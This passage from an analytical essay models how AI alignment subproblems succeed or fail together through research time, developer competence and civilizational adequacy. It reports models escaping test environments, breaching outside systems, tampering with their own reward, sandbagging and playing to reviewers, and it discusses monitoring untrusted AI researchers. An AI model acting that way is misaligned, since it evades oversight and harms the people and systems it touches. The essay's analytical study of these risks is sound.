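With 2 years, each subproblem has a 33% chance, and with 10 years, 86%. The average is 60%, so the independent product is about 0.08. The chance that all five succeed is

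0.5 × 0.33⁵ + 0.5 × 0.86⁵ = 0.24

which is about three times as high. More than 99% of it comes from the ten-year case. The correlation between any two subproblems is only 0.30.

As with the tainted food, the gap exists only because the cause is uncertain. If everyone knew the deadline was six years away, multiplying would give the right answer, 17%. The next table gives the chances for other known deadlines.

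| Years available | Each subproblem | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 70% | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 48% |
| 15 | 95% | 77% |

The first year of research adds the most to the probability of solving a single subproblem, because a later year may come after it has already been solved. That first year adds almost nothing to the probability of solving all five unless more years follow. An extra year adds the most to this joint probability after about eight years (5 × ln 5), or after 15 years if there are 20 subproblems (5 × ln 20). Solving all five takes 11.4 years on average, more than twice as long as solving a given one, because it requires waiting for the last solution.

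The curve assumes that every subproblem will eventually be solved. If there is a 30% chance that one of them has no solution people could find, the probability of solving them all can't exceed 70%, no matter how late the deadline is.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

More research time helps every subproblem, so it makes them more likely to succeed together. Dividing a fixed amount of effort makes joint success less likely, because a researcher who spends the year on oversight can't spend it on detection. Suppose one of two subproblems will get most of the effort, and each is equally likely to be the favoured one. The favoured subproblem has an 80% chance of being solved and the other has a 20% chance, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the overall chances gives a 25% chance of solving both, but the actual chance is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.

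The lopsided split also wastes effort. If success depends on effort along the same kind of curve as before, splitting the same total evenly would give each subproblem a 60% chance of success, and both would succeed 36% of the time.

The two effects can largely cancel. Suppose two subproblems have the uncertain deadline of 2 or 10 years. If they share the effort evenly, both are solved 43% of the time, compared with 36% from multiplying their separate probabilities. If one gets 80% of the effort, and again nobody knows which, both are solved 30% of the time, compared with 28% from multiplying. Competition for effort is probably strongest when the deadline is close, because a field can train more people over a decade but has to rely on the people it already has over a year.

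### Serial time

A deadline fixes the calendar time that remains, but hiring can increase the number of researcher-years available in that time. Hiring does little to shorten serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must wait for earlier ones. If a subproblem needs S years of serial work and P person-years of work that can be divided among N people, it takes at least S + P/N years.

Soares illustrated the difference with an example that uses invented numbers. Aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer guarantees failure, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Soares was answering researchers who defend work that speeds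 up AI on the grounds that it also advances alignment.

He expects studies of how current systems behave to be easy to divide among researchers, because many people can make observations at the same time, but he expects this to be harder for work that depends on finding the right concepts. In mathematics and physics, he argues, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation has the tools to recognize and replace them. A field that has to do this three times won't manage it in five years, however many people join. He has also observed that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions, so having four times as many people doesn't cut the time needed for any one project to a quarter.

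However, engineering has often moved much faster in wartime, when governments could put huge numbers of people on a problem. That works once engineers know roughly what they are trying to build, and the main disagreement is over how far alignment has reached that stage. The effect of safety work on timelines also depends on how much serial work remains in building AGI itself. If developers already have the main ideas they need, almost any extra labour brings AGI closer. If they still need a new concept, a safety project that helps with the work they can split among many people brings AGI only slightly closer.

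Serial time strengthens the correlation when several subproblems depend on the same step. Suppose all five need one conceptual advance that takes three years, after which they follow the earlier curve. With a deadline of 2 years, none of them can be solved. With 10 years, seven years remain after the advance, which gives each subproblem a 75% chance. Across both deadlines, the chance of solving all five is 12%, half of what it was without the extra step. The product of the individual chances falls further, to 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of 16.

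### Comparisons with past projects

Estimates of how much work alignment needs are very rough. One 2026 comparison of alignment with earlier technical projects uses totals that Claude and ChatGPT estimated for its author.

| Project | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment and safety so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 years |
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 200 years |
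| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 years |

The author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done, and that it is harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. If the work so far amounts to 10,000 person-years, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which falls between those two projects. The field is not on course to finish before the author expects superintelligence to arrive.

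The range for alignment is wide partly because the two language models disagreed, and the author found no clear reason for the disagreement. The estimate of how much work is already done is one person's impression. The P versus NP row is a reason for caution about the whole method, because researchers can put thousands of person-years into a problem without anyone being able to tell how close it is to a solution. Money and people can make up for a short deadline if alignment resembles Apollo, but mostly can't if it resembles P versus NP.

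### How much time is thought to reduce the risk

The best-known estimates of what a slower pace would achieve come from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In 2025 he outlined scenarios ordered by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports his estimates for the two ends of the range. In Plan D, which is close to today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, and Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of takeover at about 45%. In Plan A, a strong and enforced international agreement slows development, and he puts the risk at about 7%.

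Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A, and his later figure for it is about 19%. According to a footnote to the CeSIA essay, his earlier, lower figure requires a nearly ideal version of the plan. With the later figure, the reduction from Plan D to Plan A is 58% instead of 84%.

The later figure comes from the scenario *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt helped to write. thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives the scenario considers. In Plan B, the United States sabotages foreign projects to gain time. In Plan C, "burn the lead", the leading developer spends its head start on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S shuts down development.

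Greenblatt's numbers are one person's judgement. He came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, but predicting a year of progress is different from predicting a takeover, which nobody has seen. Besides more time, Plan A also has enforcement and far more people taking the danger seriously, and the CeSIA essay attributes part of the reduction to these.

Greenblatt's figures would create little correlation between the subproblems if avoiding takeover required solving all five, and if they were equally likely to be solved and independent within each plan. The 45% risk under Plan D would then mean an 89% chance of solving each subproblem, and the 19% risk under Plan A would mean 96%. Someone who thought the two plans equally likely would put the chance of solving all five at 68%, while multiplying the average chances for each subproblem would give 67%. The difference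 is small because Greenblatt gives a much better chance of survival under Plan D than the exponential example gives with a two-year deadline, so learning which plan the world follows would change each subproblem's chance only slightly. Research time creates a strong correlation mainly for people who think a short deadline would leave most of the subproblems unsolved.

### Time gained and sought in 2026

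Companies' pauses in 2026 were short. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, this time until it was confident that it had better safeguards. A company's pause postpones the deadline only if no rival would have reached it first. Even if a two-week pause delayed a two-year deadline by the full two weeks, the chance of solving all five subproblems in the exponential example would rise only from 0.39% to 0.42%.

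In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress in the hope of gaining an "extra year or two". Adding one year to a two-year deadline raises the joint probability from 0.4% to 1.9%, and adding two raises it to 5.1%. The same additions to a ten-year deadline raise it from 48% to 56% and 62%. An extra year or two therefore raises the probability by more percentage points if there was already a fair amount of time.

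AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario with Greenblatt's later figure, proposes delaying superintelligence by a decade. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't act. Under its Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the decade is meant to allow time to solve alignment and distribute AI's benefits.

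Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives several reasons not to ask for fifty years of research time. Agreements between rival powers break down, sometimes within a couple of years, as the nuclear deal with Iran did. The plan also assumes that about 1.5% of computer chips would stay hidden from inspectors, and by its calculations a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train a dangerous system on ordinary academic hardware. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

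An agreement that could end at any moment helps less than its average length suggests. Suppose an agreement lasts ten years on average but has the same chance of collapsing each year, and all five subproblems must be solved before it collapses. The chance of solving them all is then 37%, compared with 48% if the deadline were known to be exactly ten years away. Multiplying the five separate chances under the unreliable agreement would give 13%. The actual chance is higher because the outcomes all depend on how long the agreement lasts and are therefore strongly correlated, but it is still lower than under the reliable agreement.

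### AI researchers as added time

Plan A also relies on AI systems to do most of the research. In the scenario, developers stop raising capabilities in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human minds, and set billions of them to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten describes this stage as lasting about ten years, although in the scenario people trust the systems enough to hand over some authority around 2040. Astral Codex Ten also describes the work as tens of billions of researcher-years, which is more than a million times the human total so far if that total is about 10,000.

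Those researcher-years would not all be useful, because some steps can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers the same limit for research on AI itself. If automating research would otherwise lead to explosive progress, a mild limit would only slow it, while a severe one would prevent it. But AI systems might shorten serial work too. Epoch AI points out that each copy could quickly become more intelligent and better at judging which research to pursue, which would help even if adding more copies did not.

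AI labour also speeds up the work that brings the deadline closer. In the exponential example, the chance of success depends only on the ratio between the time available and the average time a subproblem takes. If AI triples the pace of alignment research but cuts the time available to a third, the chance of success stays the same. If it triples the pace while an agreement keeps a two-year deadline in place, the effect is the same as having six years, and the chance of solving all five subproblems rises from 0.4% to 17%. This is why Plan A combines automated research with a ceiling on capabilities.

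Some evidence already suggests that AI systems can do part of the work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is encouraging for known problems where people can check whether the failure is gone. It is weaker evidence that AI systems can do the tasks without clear criteria that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Using the same AI researchers for every subproblem gives all the results a shared weakness. If the researchers conceal their aims, or merely make mistakes that people tend to miss, the work on specification, oversight and detection will all be unreliable. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they are trustworthy. If they are, each of the five subproblems has a 95% chance of being solved, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. The chance of solving all five is then 54%, well above the 16% it would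 be if the subproblems had the same individual chances but were independent. However, more labour from these researchers can't raise the joint probability much above 70%. It would reach about 70% if extra labour let trustworthy researchers solve each subproblem 99.9% of the time, or if the chance that the researchers are trustworthy rose from 70% to 90% with no extra labour.

People might not find out which case they were in. An untrustworthy AI could produce five convincing solutions as easily as a trustworthy one, so the apparent successes would not be evidence that the AI could be trusted. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that an AI that deliberately holds back is also hard to catch.

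Astral Codex Ten calls this a bootstrapping problem and gives two replies. First, systems no smarter than the best humans may still be close enough to current ones for current alignment methods to work fairly well. Second, the plan doesn't depend on this, because it keeps the systems in guarded data centres where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and refer anything suspicious to people. Researchers would first get enough useful work out of systems nobody fully trusts to build more trustworthy ones, and only then give the new systems most of the research.

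These precautions are better suited to preventing an escape than to catching a subtly wrong theory. Monitors from several companies may fail to flag the same mistaken argument if their training was similar. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Soares says that people working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he expects that people would press on instead of accepting it. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because the evidence it produced might persuade world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

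## Developer competence as a shared cause

A solution to a subproblem may go unused because the company building the system doesn't recognize it or won't accept the delay it requires. The same managers, reviewers and security staff usually deal with all five subproblems, so if they are bad at judging work on one, they will probably be bad at judging the rest.

### What a competent developer needs

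Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) is a list he wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like. It describes several levels for each dimension, from "token" upwards.

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone with final authority, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
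| Closure | All staff agree to keep key research secret, even from colleagues who don't need it |
| Operational security | A major government couldn't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders commit to preserving people's values and rights, and put not destroying humanity ahead of other good they might do |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead who can devise new alignment measures has almost unlimited authority, and everyone expects the work to be extremely hard |
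| Resources | The project is two years ahead of anyone else |

Yudkowsky thinks a good project needs all six items, so the list is itself a conjunctive model. The items can also conflict, since military-grade security would require a powerful backer, and he doubted that a project with one could keep a trustworthy command.

For the five subproblems, competence mostly means noticing problems early, telling real solutions from false ones, giving authority to people who can do both, keeping the work secure, and accepting cost and delay. Yudkowsky explored several of these in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries, and she asks Coral, a security expert, how to make the drones secure.

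Coral is alarmed that Mr. Topaz, the startup's head, dismisses worries about fraud by saying that of course the drones won't give money to just anyone. He is imagining how the system will work when he should be imagining how it might fail. Many programmers have what Coral calls ordinary paranoia and can apply the standard defences. Security mindset is the rarer ability to work out how to make a new kind of system robust when there are no standard defences to copy. A team without it tends to fix the bugs found in ordinary testing and ship the product with flaws that appear only when something searches for them.

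Telling real solutions from false ones is harder still, because of what Coral calls Paul Graham's Design Paradox. Most chief executives lack good taste in design, so they can't tell which designers have it. A company that tried to hire another Steve Jobs would end up with someone good at impersonating him. Yudkowsky considers alignment mindset the hardest of his six dimensions to acquire for the same reason. He added that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, or possibly Christiano, a claim that readers without the skill can't check either.

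Authority matters because an adviser has to win an argument every time safety requires a sacrifice. For a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full time, one of them a cofounder. She also expects a secure version of a new product to take at least 50% or two years longer to develop, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic minimum.

Poor security can undo success on every subproblem at once. Yudkowsky expected that for at least a year, a careful project would not yet be able to use its AGI to protect the world. During that time, he expected, anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards and run it at full power.

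### Multiplying the odds

Amber hopes that a little advice might raise the drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that success often follows a logistic curve, on which an improvement multiplies the odds rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes them five times better leaves them at 200,000 to 1, still roughly a 0% chance. She thinks it could make sense to look for ways to raise a project's chance from 15% to 30% or 80%.

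The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p). If an improvement multiplies the odds by k, the new probability is

kp / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose greater competence multiplies the odds of solving each of five subproblems by five, and the subproblems are independent at any given level of competence.

| Each subproblem before | Each after | All five before | All five after |
|---|---|---|---|
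| 1% | 4.8% | 0.00000001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 36% | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 68% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 83% | 3.1% | 40% |
| 70% | 92% | 17% | 66% |
| 90% | 98% | 59% | 90% |

If each of the five subproblems starts with a 10% chance of being solved, improving all of them raises the chance of solving them all about 580-fold, but it stays below 1%. If each starts at 50%, that chance rises only 13-fold but gains 37 percentage points. It rises much less if only one of the five improves from 50% to 83%, going from 3.1% to 5.2%.

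The table shows the effect of a known improvement. Like research time, competence creates a correlation only when it is uncertain, so the following examples treat the lower and higher levels as equally likely. If the lower level gives each subproblem a 10% chance of success, multiplying the subproblems' overall chances gives 0.06%, while the true joint probability is 0.29%. If the lower level gives each a 50% chance, multiplying gives 13%, while the true figure is 22%. The proportional error is larger when the developer is weak, but correcting it makes little difference because the chance of success is negligible either way.

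The dialogue contains no data for the curve, and a real improvement might multiply the odds of solving some subproblems much more than others. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought both OpenAI and DeepMind were still at the bottom of the curve for alignment mindset. That judgement is now nine years old, and he did not base it on any measurement.

### Is security a good model for alignment?

Computer security may be the wrong comparison. A security engineer can't choose the attacker's aims, but an AI developer shapes the system's aims through training, and if the training works, there is no attacker. Neural networks also tend to tolerate small errors that would break ordinary software, and engineers have improved them mainly through trial and error. A developer who treated every model as an enemy might therefore take precautions that add little.

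The reply is that the danger in Yudkowsky's argument comes from optimization, with or without malice. Any process that searches hard for a high score is liable to find flaws in the scoring, and training is such a process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, though nobody had designed this behaviour as an attack. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

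The objection still has some force, because developers have remedies that security engineers lack. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to a copy of the model from before it had learned the habit, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. Security engineers can't return a human attacker to an earlier state. Developers therefore seem to need a security expert's suspicion when they decide what training will reward, though they may be able to recover from more of their mistakes. Competence is a shared cause on either view, but the two views differ on which skills matter most.

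### Whether good practices go together

A forecaster can treat competence as a single factor only if its parts tend to occur together. The best available comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June.

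| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
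| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |

The same three companies lead in all six domains. When letter grades are converted to grade points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, the average correlation between pairs of domains is 0.85.

The current harms domain fits least well. It covers results, such as scores on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents, while most of the others cover what companies plan, do internally or disclose. It correlates with the other five domains at 0.60 to 0.79, whereas those five correlate with each other at 0.85 to 0.97. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, do better than Meta on current harms but worse on risk assessment and safety frameworks. Having good procedures in one area is therefore more strongly associated with having them in other areas than with good results.

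Even the high correlations may partly reflect the method. The experts relied mainly on public information, so a company that discloses little can score badly in every domain whatever it does in private. One of the indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The same expert could also grade several domains, and a good impression from one may have affected their grades in another. Nine companies are too few to separate competence from wealth, which helps pay for work in all six domains.

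All nine companies are weak on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade is D+. The reviewers also found weaknesses that correspond closely to the parts of competence:

- **Noticing problems.** Almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.
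- **Authority.** OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.
- **Cost and delay.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

The correlations in the index are across companies, meaning that a company that does better than its rivals in one domain tends to do better in others. This is useful to a forecaster who doesn't know which company will build the first dangerously capable system, because the choice of company would affect every subproblem. If the builder is sure to be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, much of the variation among possible builders disappears, along with much of the correlation it creates.

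A forecaster who already knows which company will build the AI needs to know whether that company, if it does worse than expected on one subproblem, is likely to do worse than expected on the others. A table of grades can't show this because it has only one set of results for each company.

### One weakness inside one company

Anthropic has described how a single weakness affected several subproblems. By spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, faster than its staff and software could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, a specification failure that can also lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of training runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would harm oversight and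 detection.

Anthropic traced the accidental training to several misconfigurations and also found other problems caused by messy code. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. The repair helped with both the cheating and the exposed reasoning, as one would expect if the two problems had a common cause. However, the account comes from the company itself and covers only one period.

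Competence in one area also did not always carry over to others. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a security campaign that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers also left their usual work. But the company concedes that the campaign missed evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors.

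### One contractor, four companies

Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all breached outside systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular attributed the breaches to a single issue and notified the companies in late July. The companies disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. OpenAI's breach is distinct from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed test environment.

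Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three cases involved Irregular. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The earliest dated from April, and neither company had noticed. A misunderstanding between the two had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no access. In some runs, a model kept going after it saw evidence that its target was real.

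The other explanations are similar. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration that gave models internet access in tests meant to be isolated. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to the company's controls on internet access. In The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular's chief executive added that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

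In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it described them as a failure of operational security and also as evidence of two alignment problems: its models had explained away signs that the targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The July diagnosis pointed mainly to a need for better test environments, while the August one also requires changes to training.

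Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, although the company maintains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Irregular also plans better documentation and monitoring of its logs, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and resumed them with new rules for testers. Tests must run without internet access by default, and testers must check this before each evaluation. Testers must also tell the model what it may not do, rather than just describe its environment, and monitor its actions in real time.

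The shared contractor correlated failures across companies, which has a different effect from correlation across subproblems. Suppose four companies each use a different contractor, and each contractor independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one company is affected is 34%, and the chance that all four are is 0.01%. If they share a contractor, both chances are 10%, so a world that relies on one careful developer to make up for others' failures is much more likely to lose that backup. A common set of rules for testers has the same effect if the rules have a gap that nobody has noticed.

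Yudkowsky argued that when two projects join, the combined project is only as good on each dimension as the weaker of the two. Similarly, when a company gives a contractor access to its models, the company's own security can't make up for an open connection on the contractor's machines.

The four affected companies also have the four highest overall grades in the index. They may have had these incidents partly because they pay for outside tests that less careful companies skip, so a count of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of incompetence. The count may also be incomplete. Before Google's disclosure, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the same flaw had affected any of its other clients.

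## Civilizational adequacy as a shared cause

The companies that used Irregular's tests also share rivals, investors and governments, which affect how careful each company can be. A society that handles AI badly will tend to leave every developer with less time and less reason to use that time well. Civilizational adequacy could therefore make all five subproblems succeed or fail together, largely through its effect on research time and developer competence.

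### What adequacy means

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is about guessing where society will effectively pursue a widely desired goal. He calls part of society adequate at a task if people have already taken the obvious, cheap opportunities to do it. For example, it is adequate at saving lives at $10 each if people are already using every obvious way to save 10,000 lives for $100,000.

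Adequacy differs from the efficiency of a stock market. Someone who can predict that a share will fall can profit by betting against it, and such bets soon correct the price. Nobody can bet against an individual house, so it may stay overpriced even if thousands of people know it. Opportunities to do good can also stay open even when people notice them, because those people may gain nothing by taking them.

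Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified model of academic research in which every project needs a researcher and a grant-maker. Researchers take any project that promises at least two citations per day of work, and grant-makers fund any project that brings enough prestige per dollar. A project that would do enormous good but brings neither citations nor prestige never happens. Adding a researcher who cares only about doing good doesn't help, because nobody will fund the work, and neither does adding such a grant-maker, because no qualified researcher will do it. If only one side had bad incentives, one altruist on that side could be enough.

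In a later chapter, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. The people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from a good one. People with the relevant information may be unable to get it to the decision-makers. And a society may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone, though everyone would gain if they all changed together. All three could plausibly affect AI. A company's executives would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster, regulators know less about a model than its developer does, and a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

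When forecasting alignment, it is more useful to judge civilizational adequacy by whether companies and governments will take precautions that experts already know about and that require little effort or money given the danger. Comparing a civilization with a much more intelligent one doesn't help with the forecast, because every civilization is inadequate by that standard.

### From adequacy to time and competence

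Adequacy mostly works by influencing the other causes. An enforced international agreement would give every developer more time. Laws and customers that reward caution make a careful company more likely to lead, while a race for market share makes this less likely. Warnings are more likely to lead to action if regulators have the staff to understand them and the authority to stop a release.

Adequacy also affects how many developers are in a position to cause a catastrophe. One forecaster put the risk of catastrophe from the first AGI project at about 5%, but the overall risk at about 25%, because every later project has to go well too.

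Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilizational adequacy is good. Research time is sufficient 80% of the time if adequacy is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. The same holds for developer competence, and the two are independent once adequacy is fixed. Each is then sufficient 38% of the time overall (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). The chance that both are sufficient is

0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22

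compared with 0.38², or 14%, if they were independent.

Now suppose each of the five subproblems has a 90% chance of being solved if both time and competence are sufficient, and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance of solving all five is 13%. A forecaster who accounts for time and competence but treats them as independent of each other gets 8.5%. Multiplying the five separate chances, 28% each, gives 0.16%. In this example, ignoring the subproblems' shared dependence on time and competence causes much more error than ignoring civilizational adequacy, which affects both.

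It is easy to count the same cause several times in a chain of causes. In the example, an adequate civilization matters only because it makes enough time and a competent developer more likely, and both can occur without it, so the right figure is still 22%. A pessimist may instead treat all three as separate requirements and multiply 0.3 × 0.38 × 0.38 to get 4%, which counts adequacy more than once.

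An optimist can also double-count evidence. Learning that adequacy is good raises the chance of a competent developer from 38% to 80%. If the optimist then learns that there is enough time, the chance should stay at 80%, because time is evidence about the developer only through adequacy, which is already known. Treating the two discoveries as separate evidence would raise it to 90%.

Civilizational adequacy can also affect alignment success in ways that don't depend on how much time there is or how competent the developer is. For example, a government can directly fund research on neural networks, so adequacy would still matter somewhat to a forecaster who already knew both of those things.

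### Soares on humanity's competence

Soares expected readers to object that his long list of requirements was unfair because the items are probably correlated. He agreed that they are, since solving one problem is evidence that people can solve the others. He therefore put the chance of survival above the product of the chances of solving each problem. He thought the main link between the problems was humanity's general competence, and said his whole argument could fail if humanity were about to become much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else.

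He did not expect this to happen. His main evidence was the US federal government's response to COVID-19. By his account, it banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He added that one small community did most of the technical work on AGI alignment, and that most of this work did not seem to address the problems he considered lethal. Some people hoped that an early AI accident would make everyone take the danger seriously. He replied that the pandemic had been a similar warning and had not produced a competent response.

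Soares's COVID-19 evidence is a single case, which he chose because it went badly. The same government also helped pay for vaccines that reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery. If a government were equally competent at everything, we wouldn't expect such different results in the same emergency. The contrast gives some reason to hope that society could handle AI better than it handled testing. But it also suggests that competence varies from task to task. That would make competence a weaker common cause, and it would be less misleading to multiply the subproblems' probabilities as if they were independent.

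Soares suspected that forecasters share an error: people who work on the technical side can see that it is in poor shape but imagine that policy is going well, and people in policy imagine the reverse. If he is right, a forecaster who asks outsiders about each part of the problem will get an overestimate for every part.

He also claimed that however many problems he listed, his probability of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence. The earlier floor formula implies that this holds only if a competent humanity would be nearly certain to solve every problem on the list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he is wrong and the list has 50 independent problems. Leaving aside survival in an incompetent world, the chance of survival is 9.5% if a competent humanity would solve each problem 99.9% of the time, but only 0.8% if it would solve each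 one 95% of the time.

Defining competence as whatever it takes to solve all the problems would make the claim true, but circular. Some items on the list also depend on more than competence. The first, that a workable strategy for deploying AGI exists, depends partly on the technology. If that has only a 60% chance of being true, a 10% chance of being wrong about competence gives at most a 6% chance of survival.

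### Karnofsky on success without much competence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks success may need much less competence than this. In 2023 he imagined a future in which the groups that focus on existential risk from AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no surprising insights. He still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% and called this possibility "success without dignity".

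He begins with systems of roughly human ability, which might be easy to align. Imitating a huge amount of human text could give a system the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little further training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Companies also have commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, to reward behaviour accurately and test their products thoroughly.

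If that works, safe systems might come to outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems could then help find a cheap alignment method that works for more capable AI, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards. They might also become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable AI. Karnofsky thinks any one of these could be enough, even if the others fail.

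He also argues from history that most successful human ventures look messy up close, citing the eradication of smallpox and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. A bed net with holes may still prevent malaria. These examples are as selective as Soares's, since Karnofsky chose cases that went well.

Karnofsky considers three objections and thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. The first is that AI might move far beyond human ability before anyone has safe human-level systems. The second is that even human-level ability might be very hard to get without ambitious, misaligned aims. The third is that attackers might have such an advantage that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. Suppose each objection has a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be enough to refute his picture. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is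 only about 22%. That is still consistent with his figure of more than 10%, but it is far below the 60% chance that any given objection is wrong.

One condition he relied on has since become less favourable. In 2023 the most capable models had learned mostly by imitating text, with very little reinforcement learning, and he guessed this would change. Anthropic's flawed training environments show how heavier use of reinforcement learning can go wrong.

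The disagreement also affects how misleading the independent product is, because competence matters less as a common cause when success depends less on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it solves each of the five subproblems 90% of the time. If an incompetent humanity would solve each only 10% of the time, the joint probability is 5.9%, about 300 times the independent product of 0.02%. If an incompetent humanity would solve each 60% of the time, the joint probability is 13% and the independent product is 9.9%.

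### How institutions have responded

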